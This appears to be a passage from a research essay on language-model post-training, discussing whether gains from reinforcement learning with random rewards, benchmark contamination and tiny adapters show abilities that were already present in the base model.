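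An ability that exists before reinforcement learning need not come from pretraining. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned through SFT to solve arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards, or both. During reinforcement learning, the model trained on both directions learned to choose the right one for each type of problem. Models trained on only one direction improved on one type and hardly at all on the other. The strategies came from SFT, which is itself post-training. A tiny adapter on an instruction-tuned model may likewise rely on abilities learned in earlier post-training.

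Yue and colleagues found that SFT can extend what a model is able to solve. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers beat the base model at every number of attempts they tested.

### Random rewards

If reinforcement learning mainly elicits existing abilities, it might work even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that it sometimes does. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the 29.1 points gained with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

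The result is surprising because random rewards should favour every answer equally. Under GRPO, the random scores average zero within each group, so their updates should roughly cancel. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, which limits how far one step can change a token's probability, stops the updates from cancelling and favours what the model already does often. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead links the gains to model strength, since a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

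In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers it couldn't have memorised. For a checkpoint from near the end of the main pretraining stage, training with correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added only 4.3. After the model had trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more specialised pretraining data, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

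Since random rewards contain no information about correct answers, this gain is an even purer case than the 208-bit adapter.

Everything the model needed must have come from its own weights, the prompts and the training procedure. But the effect was erratic across twelve checkpoints from this later stage. The average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three of them.

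The questions seem to matter little. Mao and colleagues replaced them with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and mark the final answer. Accuracy still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Picking the best of 32 runs requires correct answers to compare against and can add up to 5 bits of information, so the average is a fairer measure. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to generate its answers more reliably.

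They also found two OLMo 2 checkpoints that both scored 3.5% before training but reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. An ability can therefore be much easier to reach in one model than in another with the same starting score.

### Contaminated benchmarks

A small adapter may also elicit memorized test material. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In one set of experiments, only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

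This weakens the counting argument's usual conclusion. A 208-bit adapter is too small to contain the answers, but it might make a model more likely to recall answers it saw in pretraining. The ability that was "already there" would then be memory rather than mathematical skill. Many of the best results for tiny adapters come from Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, so this explanation could apply to them.

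Contamination can't account for all of the gains. Mao and colleagues got theirs on synthetic problems, and constant steering vectors recovered 80 to 92% of full fine-tuning's gain on MATH in two Llama models. Repeating the 13-number experiment on problems written after the model's release would show how much of its gain depends on memorization.

### New facts and long training runs

Small adapters should fail when a task requires information that the base model doesn't have. A random eight-digit number contains 26.6 bits, so a 208-bit adapter can store at most seven such numbers, however long it trains. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) reports a capacity of 2 bits per parameter in fully trained models. At that rate, a rank-1 LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could store about 200,000 such numbers. *Bits That Count* reports that capacity limits measured with excess description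 length predict when LoRA will fall short of full fine-tuning.

The results of long reinforcement learning runs are harder to predict. The rewards can carry far more bits than 13 numbers can hold, but a tiny adapter can still improve without storing most of them. The outcome depends on whether the strategies that emerge have a short description given the base model.

Abdulsalam and colleagues' circuit task would be a good test of this, because the starting model rarely finds the short solutions even in 1,024 attempts. Researchers could use it to train adapters with 13, 1,000 and a million parameters. If only the larger adapters learned the new strategies, and better optimisation didn't help the smallest, adapter size would be useful evidence of how much the model had to build. If 13 parameters were enough, a tiny adapter could assemble a strategy that the base model almost never uses, and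 its size would be poor evidence of whether the ability was already there.
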